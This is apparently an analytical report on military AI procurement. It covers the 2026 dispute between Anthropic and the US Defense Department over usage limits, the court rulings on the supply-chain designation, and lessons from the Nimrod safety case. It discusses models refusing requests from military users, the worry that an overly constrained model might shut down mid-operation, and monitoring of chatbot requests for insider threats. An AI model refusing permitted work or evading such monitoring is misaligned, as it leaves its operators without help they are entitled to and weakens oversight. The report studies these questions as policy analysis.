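The replacements that depend on a user's unit would give a thief with a cyber specialist's password the specialist's permissions. The monitoring would also need to look for odd behaviour, such as a supply clerk suddenly asking about flaws in the network. But soldiers who know that a chatbot may report them to their commander might stop telling it anything, including that they need help. Eoyang asks when the system should alert a user's superiors but doesn't settle the question, and gives no figures on how often these dangers arise.

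Eoyang wants DoD and AI companies to develop models that detect such threats in real time. With a system like Claude Gov, which the supplier can't see into, DoD or its contractors would have to provide staff to read the alerts and add a way to block requests.

### How the American dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and moved to Claude Gov in March 2025. DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

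These exceptions became a problem in late 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD's new AI platform for unclassified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out what followed:

- **Autumn 2025:** DoD told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exceptions.
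- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the new AI strategy. It instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every DoD contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise DoD would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
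- **26 February:** Amodei refused publicly.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with DoD within hours.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day DoD's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

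Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also gave reasons for distrusting Anthropic that had less to do with the clause's wording. He said Anthropic's leaders had told DoD at a December meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If so, that was a poor offer, because a crew defending a ship against drones can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

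An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told DoD that the company did not object to that use. Even so, a military that relies on a model could reasonably be alarmed if the model's maker asks questions about an operation.

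### Two rulings on one dispute

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March. Lin (2026) left DoD free to move to other suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. It weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

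| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why DoD acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| DoD's procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
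| Result | Designation blocked | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

The appeals court's ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so that it stops working as it should. Anthropic argued that the word, like the terms around it, implies malice. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, disagreed because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the Associated Press reported in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive interference, not a company openly enforcing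 known limits on its own product.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was probably the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a soldier's request.

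The ruling could affect many companies besides Anthropic. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a non-paying customer would now count as a supply-chain risk. Other leading AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so many of them might meet the definition under the majority's reading, and DoD would choose when to apply it.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

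DoD can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The Associated Press reported that the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors don't have to remove its products until a DoD contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The other designation remains blocked.

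Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing DoD's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

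DoD ordered the removal of Claude on 5 March and had mostly replaced it six months later. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

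The break isn't complete. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that DoD did not use Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The San Francisco court noted press reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of DoD, had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. In December, Anthropic began offering a newer version to approved American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

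In the same interview, Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he described is broader than the restrictions in the court records, and RedState, which supports the administration, reported that Anthropic had permitted weapons development. Michael may have had Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy in mind. The difference matters because a military would find it much harder to accommodate a supplier that banned all weapons work.

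### Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

DoD now uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, a system that the software company Palantir runs for it. Versions of both adapted for government also became available on GenAI.mil in the summer of 2026. The lawsuit revealed an unusual amount about Claude Gov's safeguards, and much less is public about those for ChatGPT and Grok.

| | Claude Gov | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government |
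|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the supplier rules out | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | Few public details |
| Trained behaviour | Adapted for national security work | Adapted for government, few public details | Adapted for government, few public details |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that the supplier can't see, no blocking | An agreed "safety layer", few public details | Few public details |

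*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed its three bans in a statement of principles on 8 July. On paper, they cover more than Anthropic's two, yet DoD accepted OpenAI's terms and blacklisted Anthropic. DoD objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain it "beyond what is in the law". If OpenAI's bans only repeat existing law, they place no new limits on DoD, which may explain the different treatment.

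The wording could also matter. A model that picks out targets for another system, which then fires by itself, might not count as "directing" the weapon, though it would probably fall under a ban on taking part in lethal autonomous warfare. Only the definitions in the contracts could show which company has the stricter terms. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum to Anthropic's staff, but this is weak evidence about the layer because he runs a competitor that had just lost the work.

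Other shortcomings may limit these tools more than refusals do. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an inbox or build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Michael, who had an interest in showing that the replacement had gone well, said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

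A military that uses several models also works under several sets of safety terms. If an intelligence cell switches models because the first is slow, the new one may refuse a task that the old one performed, or perform one that the first supplier had ruled out. A commander with several AI suppliers therefore needs a list of their restrictions, much like the list of reservations at the front of a NATO publication.

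### Who should set the limits

DoD's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor the armed forces can vote out a technology company's managers. Katsas called it deeply sobering that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, and equally sobering that an unconstrained one might invent targets. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary have to balance these two dangers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor means no harm.

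Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that DoD's spokesman also said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's two exceptions would therefore restrict DoD less in practice, but that doesn't settle who decides the borderline cases. If an analyst tracing a foreign spy's contacts collects the records of 5,000 Americans, someone has to decide whether that is mass surveillance, and DoD didn't want a supplier to make that decision.

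Anthropic's argument has two parts. The first is that it knows where its own model fails. Amodei told DoD that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how these models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from doubts about DoD's expertise in its operations. Suppose a drone's software recognises 99% of enemy tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. The share of its targets that are wrong depends heavily on where it flies:

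| Vehicles in the area | Tanks flagged | Others flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tanks, 500 others | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 tanks, 990 others | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |

Neither the supplier nor the military can judge the danger alone, because the supplier may know the 1% error rate but only the military knows what is in the area. This supports the supplier's right to insist on honest tests more than it supports a permanent ban. Amodei's public objection was that some uses are beyond what "today's technology" can do safely, so a limit on those uses could include a test for lifting it.

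The other part of the argument is that the law lags behind the technology. An American agency might lawfully buy location records and read public posts, but until recently it had too few staff to combine them for millions of people. A model could do that. Legislators who wrote the existing rules relied, perhaps without noticing, on the amount of labour this would take. The company has no special technical knowledge on this point, and any citizen could object to Congress about what the law permits.

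DoD writes some of the rules that define "lawful", which weakens its position. For example, it can revise Directive 3000.09 or waive the reviews the directive requires. A promise to follow the directive protects against a rogue unit, but much less against a change of policy by DoD's leadership.

It seems sensible to treat the two exceptions differently. A reliability limit should be based on tests that both sides can see, and should end when the model passes them. A limit on surveillance is a political choice that Congress is better placed to make, and OpenAI has said it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, a supplier can decline to sell for a particular use, and the military can buy elsewhere. Amodei offered several times to help DoD move to another supplier.

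### What other countries ask of suppliers

Most armed forces have less buying power than DoD, so they depend more on settling these questions before they sign. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) reviewed policy documents and interviewed officials for *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study of how states buy military AI. They found states working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps, and trying different ways to get assurance that a system is lawful, safe and reliable. They also found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI while speeding up their purchases.

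Purchasing systems that states built for aircraft don't suit software well. The American F-35 fighter took about 15 years from concept to first delivery, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. If a supplier replaces its model every two months and a military needs three months to test each one, the military must skip versions or test only what has changed.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test methods. A supplier that knows the requirements early can build them in, which costs less than adding them later. The contract then determines what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for which failures. Some states lack staff with the technical knowledge to do this, and suppliers may be unwilling to reveal commercial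 secrets.

The study divides a typical purchase into six phases. Safety terms for an AI model could fit into them like this:

1. **Assess the need.** List the tasks the model is for, and the ones it must never do.
2. **Specify requirements.** Turn principles into numbers, such as the highest acceptable rate of wrong refusals and of wrong targets.
3. **Look for suppliers.** Ask each one for its usage limits, its trained refusals and the monitoring it would keep.
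4. **Evaluate and negotiate.** Run the military's own tests, then settle each disputed limit with its reason and a condition for lifting it.
5. **Manage the contract.** Require notice of every new version, repeat the tests, and agree on emergency exceptions beforehand so that nobody has to phone the supplier during an attack.
6. **Review.** Reopen the terms when the model, the law or the mission changes.

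Goussac and Boulanin limit their study to AI for military operations and leave out support work such as logistics and personnel. An army would need to cover support work too, because office staff also use these models, and an insider in the personnel department can steal data as easily as one in a headquarters.

The contract should also cover what happens when the relationship ends. DoD needed more than six months to replace one supplier, even though it had several others to choose from. A smaller force could ask for a year's notice before a supplier withdraws or changes its terms, and keep a second model tested and ready.

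## Checking whether the adapted framework still protects

An organisation can mark every change to a borrowed framework and negotiate every term, and the result may still protect nobody. Serious accidents are usually too rare to reveal this in time, so the organisation has to look for earlier signs. Four failures are worth checking for:

| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| The rules change on paper while the work stays the same | Records show full compliance, but staff describe doing their jobs as they did before |
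| Someone removes a protective part without understanding its purpose | Nobody can name the danger that the part dealt with |
| A borrowed term lowers an existing standard | A system that failed under the old rule passes under the new one |
| The source body revises its text and the local version stays behind | The local text cites an edition that the source body has replaced |

The Ontario hospitals reported almost complete use of the surgical checklist but saw little change in deaths, which may be an example of the first failure.

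A lost protection is hard to notice because nothing happens at first. Suppose a bank requires two people to be present whenever anyone copies files out of a secure room, to stop employees from stealing data. A research office borrows the rule but drops it because only one person is on duty at night. The office has lost its protection against theft by employees, but it recorded only the staffing reason.

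### Rules detached from work

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation for rules that exist only on paper. They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because society regards those rules as the proper way to work. An organisation with a safety officer and a written policy looks competent, which helps it attract money and goodwill whether or not the policy improves anything.

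When rules get in the way of the work, an organisation could drop them and lose its reputation, or follow them and work badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations avoid this choice by keeping the rules officially in place while letting staff work as they think best, which they called decoupling. It tends to last because everyone has a reason not to look closely. Managers assume that staff act in good faith, and they keep inspections ceremonial because a thorough one would expose the gap between the rules and the work.

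An inspector who reads only documents will pass a decoupled organisation, meaning one whose practice doesn't match its written rules. Decoupling isn't always harmful, because a nurse who ignores a badly designed form may be protecting the patient. Meyer and Rowan were proposing a theory, so their paper is a better guide to where gaps between rules and practice might appear than to how common they are.

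*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) describes a more serious version among governments in poor countries. It borrows the term "isomorphic mimicry" from biology, where a harmless animal can gain protection by resembling a dangerous one. A government can similarly copy the laws and organisation charts of a country whose institutions work. Foreign donors can easily see and reward these changes, so the government has less reason to build the abilities needed to make them work. Donors may then give the new institution more to do than it can manage, which weakens it further. The Afghan army, which depended on American contractors, fits this description fairly well.

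The schools and hospitals Meyer and Rowan describe usually function even though their formal rules are decoupled from their daily work, so they may only need to change the rules to match good practice. An organisation that has copied only the outward form of an institution may have little working practice, in which case it has to build that practice first.

The gap between what a safety document predicts and what happens in practice can sometimes be measured. Between 2001 and 2005, engineers prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. Citing service records, they estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares this estimate with the actual leaks, which numbered about 30 a year in 1988 and one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006.

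If the fleet flew 20,000 hours a year, a figure assumed to show the scale, it would have had one leak in 50 years at the estimated rate, compared with 1,300 at one a fortnight. The gap would be smaller if the engineers meant the rate for each coupling, since an aircraft has many. Even so, the authority, which regulates British military flying, considers the estimate far too optimistic.

### The Nimrod safety case

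On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009.

The fire probably began when a fuel tank overflowed during refuelling. A valve released the excess outside the aircraft, and the fuel ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the compartment had no system to put it out. If this account is right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the danger came from putting them close together.

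#### How safety cases reached British defence

A safety case was supposed to find this kind of danger. British defence took the idea from civil industry. A 1965 law required nuclear sites to have safety cases. After 1974, when Parliament began replacing detailed workplace rules with general goals, companies in other dangerous industries wrote safety cases to show they were meeting those goals.

An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*). Offshore regulations followed in 1992, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

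Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, saw a safety case as a way for an operator to show itself that its work was safe, and as part of a continuing discussion with a regulator. So the people who ran the dangerous activity had to do the thinking, and somebody outside had to challenge them. The Nimrod safety case met neither condition properly.

The move from civil to military use is not to blame for all of this. Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard evidence that civil operators were leaving safety cases to consultants and that auditors were following paper trails. The ministry therefore adopted a practice whose faults were already known, and it could have written rules against them.

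#### How engineers made it and what they missed

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod aircraft were based, had helped to draw up the safety case. Few people there knew it existed, and the complete version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

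The results included several errors that a mechanic could have corrected:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |

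The engineers also overlooked that the valve sat just ahead of the compartment, even though crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

The errors reinforced one another. Someone who believed that the compartment had a fire suppression system had less reason to ask how often the duct was hot, and someone who thought leaks almost never happened had less reason to ask about either. So an organisation should check each claim in a safety case separately against the real system, even when the argument as a whole seems sound.

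#### Why the reviewers passed it

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organisations. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and Hazard H73, the fatal one, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work.

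The ministry's project team had given the job to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. One wrong estimate of likelihood was therefore enough to stop the process from dealing with the hazard.

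Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, a rough upper limit on its yearly rate (with 95% confidence) is 3/*n*, so 30 years without this kind of fire are compatible with one every ten years. BAE also didn't add the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989. By 2004 the fleet therefore had only about 15 years of relevant experience, which is compatible with a fire every five years.

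Pressure on the ministry made close reading less likely. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while reorganising almost continuously and supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 1998 a team that reviewed the fleet warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

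The chapter criticises both the project team's leaders and these pressures. That seems right, since an overworked team can still decline to sign a document it hasn't read, but different people under the same pressures would probably have produced the same result.

#### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but change how it made them:

- The armed forces and their regulator would write them, and stop outsourcing them to industry.
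- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft would have one short document that lasted for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The name would change to "Risk Case", because the task is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- An independent authority would oversee airworthiness.

He also found that military safety cases in general were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and often existed only to satisfy the rules. He blamed some of the length on consultants who wanted to justify their invoices.

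The ministry set up the independent authority, the Military Aviation Authority, but the new name didn't last, and the authority still calls the documents safety cases. According to its manual, they are too often just stores of evidence with no argument connecting the evidence, and its audits have found that people understand the process poorly. The authority refuses to supply a template, because people might fill it in without thinking. Organisations that borrow templates run the same risk, although a small organisation with no template might write nothing at all.

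The lesson has also returned to civil industry, where the inspectors' guide from ONR, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. But *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes practice across industries as still mixed. *Safety Cases* (2020) leaves open which research methods could show how well safety cases work, and under what circumstances. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable, and his review is strong evidence of how one can go wrong, but neither his opinion nor his review measures how much good safety cases reduce accidents.

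### When a borrowed term lowers the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, think that defence is making a similar mistake with AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue as follows:

1. Before engineers can call a dangerous technology safe, a society has to decide how much risk it will accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, which was about as much as people already accepted in ordinary life. In a town of 50,000 people, that would be five deaths a year.
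2. In a democracy, Starr thought, technical experts should estimate the risk and leave the decision to institutions that answer to the public.
3. Nobody has agreed such a limit for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own, which they justify by an arms race with China and by speculative threats to human existence.
4. They have also taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and given them looser meanings.
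5. If defence bodies accept the looser meanings, they will approve systems that would have failed the older tests. Civilian systems could suffer too, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that military AI should meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence systems. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. For example, 100 analysts who each overlook 2% of threats will mostly overlook different ones, while one model running at 100 sites may overlook the same threat at all of them.

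#### Comparing two scales

One way to test the fifth step is to apply an old scale and a new one to the same danger. MIL-STD-882E is the US military's general standard for system safety. The newer scale is the one in DAGR, DoD's guide to AI risk, with its example limit of 6. Suppose a fault in an AI system could destroy a satellite worth $500 million:

| Chance of losing the satellite | MIL-STD-882E | DAGR example |
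|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Frequent, high risk | Very unlikely, scores 4, acceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Remote, serious risk | Very unlikely, scores 4, acceptable |
| 1 in 2 million | Improbable, medium risk | Very unlikely, scores 4, acceptable |

A team that used only the newer scale could accept a danger that would go to a senior official under the older one. The comparison is imperfect because MIL-STD-882E counts the chance over an item's life and DAGR may count it differently. The DAGR example also bans any risk to people, so it would still catch a deadly fault. But anyone who read "very unlikely" without looking up the numbers would miss a large drop in protection.

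This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's account of the effect, but less of their account of the cause, because DoD wrote DAGR itself. A military can therefore lower its own threshold without an AI company's help. The obvious remedy is for teams to use DoD's mapping between its AI toolkit and the older standard.

#### Replies to the argument

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer a partial reply in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, but consider it harder to apply reliably. They therefore suggest that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. This is reasonable where no failure rates are available. However, the twelve AI developers' policies discussed earlier all skip the first step, since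 none states an acceptable combination of probability and severity.

Another reply is that AI companies' thresholds deal with a different danger. Nuclear limits and MIL-STD-882E mainly cover accidents, while a capability threshold for biology covers someone deliberately using a model to make a weapon. A military that adds capability thresholds to its accident standards has more protection than before, so Khlaaf and Myers West would be right only if the thresholds replaced those standards.

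The term "safety case" shows how a replacement might happen by accident. In British defence, it means an argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In METR's template for AI developers, it is an argument about how much larger the next model can be, and it does not cover military use. An official who heard that a supplier had a safety case might easily assume that it covered targeting or logistics.

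AI companies don't always push military standards down. In its dispute with DoD, Anthropic wanted the tighter limits. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that this still left a company's managers setting limits on public risk, which Starr thought they shouldn't do, whether they were tightening the limits or loosening them.

The argument therefore seems strongest as a warning against replacing a defence body's own thresholds with an AI company's terms. The body can use the company's terms if it keeps its own thresholds in force as well. When the two disagree, it should apply the stricter one until somebody with public authority decides otherwise and records why.

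### The checks in order

An adopting organisation can look for all four failures with five checks:

1. Log every change and the reason for it.
2. Name the hazard that each dropped part addressed.
3. Test the adapted framework in an exercise or against past incidents.
4. Ask outsiders to examine it.
5. Compare it with each new edition of the source.

The log comes first because the other checks depend on knowing what changed.

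#### Logging changes with FRAME

Health researchers have a ready-made form for the log. Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019) published it in *The FRAME* as a way to report changes to proven treatments, so that others could work out which changes helped. It covers about eight points. Here is how the rail operator from the earlier example might record its decision to drop DoD's tools for examining a model from the inside:

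| FRAME's question | Entry |
|---|---|
| When did the change happen? | Before the hiring tool went live |
| Did anyone plan it? | Yes |
| Who decided? | The head of recruitment, on legal advice |
| What changed? | The evidence that the operator requires |
| Whom does it affect? | All 20 regions |
| What kind of change is it? | A substitution: the vendor supplies test results instead |
| Does it keep the core of the original? | Partly, because the operator can't check how the vendor ran the tests |
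| What was the goal, and what made the change necessary? | To get some evidence from a vendor that won't give access to the model |

Asking who decided on a change is useful because a supplier's change deserves more suspicion than one made by the people who will live with the result. Asking whether the change was planned helps find changes that staff made on the job, which a log often misses. Someone should therefore ask front-line staff every few months what they do differently from the written framework, and promise not to punish them for the answer.

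#### Naming the hazard

Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues designed FRAME for treatments, so it has no question about which hazard a dropped part addressed. The adopting organisation should add one. For the hiring tool, the hazard might be that the model uses a proxy for ethnicity, such as an applicant's postcode. The vendor's overall accuracy figures wouldn't show this, so the operator also needs results for each group of applicants.

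The entry should also record whether the hazard is still open. The thick Nimrod report would have been much harder to sign with "40% of hazards open" on its front page. A rule can support this by barring anyone from approving the framework while a hazard that could kill people is open or unclassified, unless a named senior person accepts the risk in writing.

#### Testing in an exercise or against past incidents

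An exercise tests whether staff do what the framework requires. A security team could plant harmless faults, such as a fake intruder account, and count how many its colleagues catch. If staff catch 10 out of 10, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, and the team would need 59 catches in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%. One missed fault may therefore be more informative than ten catches, which makes exercises better for finding weaknesses than for certifying that staff are reliable.

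A cheaper check uses past incidents. The organisation collects accidents and near misses, including other people's. For each one, it identifies any rule in the source text that would have prevented it and checks whether the adapted version keeps that rule. If the source text would have stopped 14 out of 20 incidents and the adapted version would stop only 11 of those, the organisation can reconsider the changes that removed protection against the other three. People tend to overestimate what a rule would have prevented, so it helps if those who score the incidents don't know which text is the adapted one.

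Testing the framework's factual claims is also worthwhile. If a tenth of the statements in a document are false, someone who picks 30 at random and checks each against the real system has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. For the Nimrod, this would have meant looking for the fire extinguisher on the aircraft itself.

#### Asking outsiders to look

Outside reviewers can fail too, as QinetiQ did. The London Review of Books essay, by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, describes a butcher whose food-hygiene plan was untrue but was passed by inspectors anyway. Reviewers need to be able to criticise an argument, which is a different skill from writing one, and they need to see the work as well as the paperwork.

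The organisation can discourage careless reviews. It could ask reviewers to list the documents they read, the places they visited and the weakest point in the argument. It could also give them the log of changes so that they can focus on the parts that differ from the source. Their contract should set the same fee whether or not they approve the framework, and someone outside the team under review should appoint them.

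#### Comparing with each new edition

An adopting organisation should write down which edition each part of its version came from and make one person responsible for watching for new ones. Some source bodies make the comparison easier. For Issue 8 of its safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence supplied a briefing pack with a document that details every change since Issue 7. Where no such list exists, the organisation has to compare the editions itself. For each passage, there are three cases that need attention:

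| Source text | Local text | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same as the old edition | Take the new wording, if its assumptions hold locally |
| Unchanged | Changed earlier | Keep the local wording, if its reason still applies |
| Changed | Changed earlier | Decide again, using the reasons for both changes |

The last case is the most dangerous, because the source body may have changed the passage after an accident. An organisation that automatically keeps its local wording would miss that lesson, and one that automatically adopts the new wording might lose a protection it added for good reason.

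The source organisation may also stop publishing new editions, as may have happened with DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit. The adopting organisation then has to schedule its own revisions and find other sources of information about new accidents and attacks.
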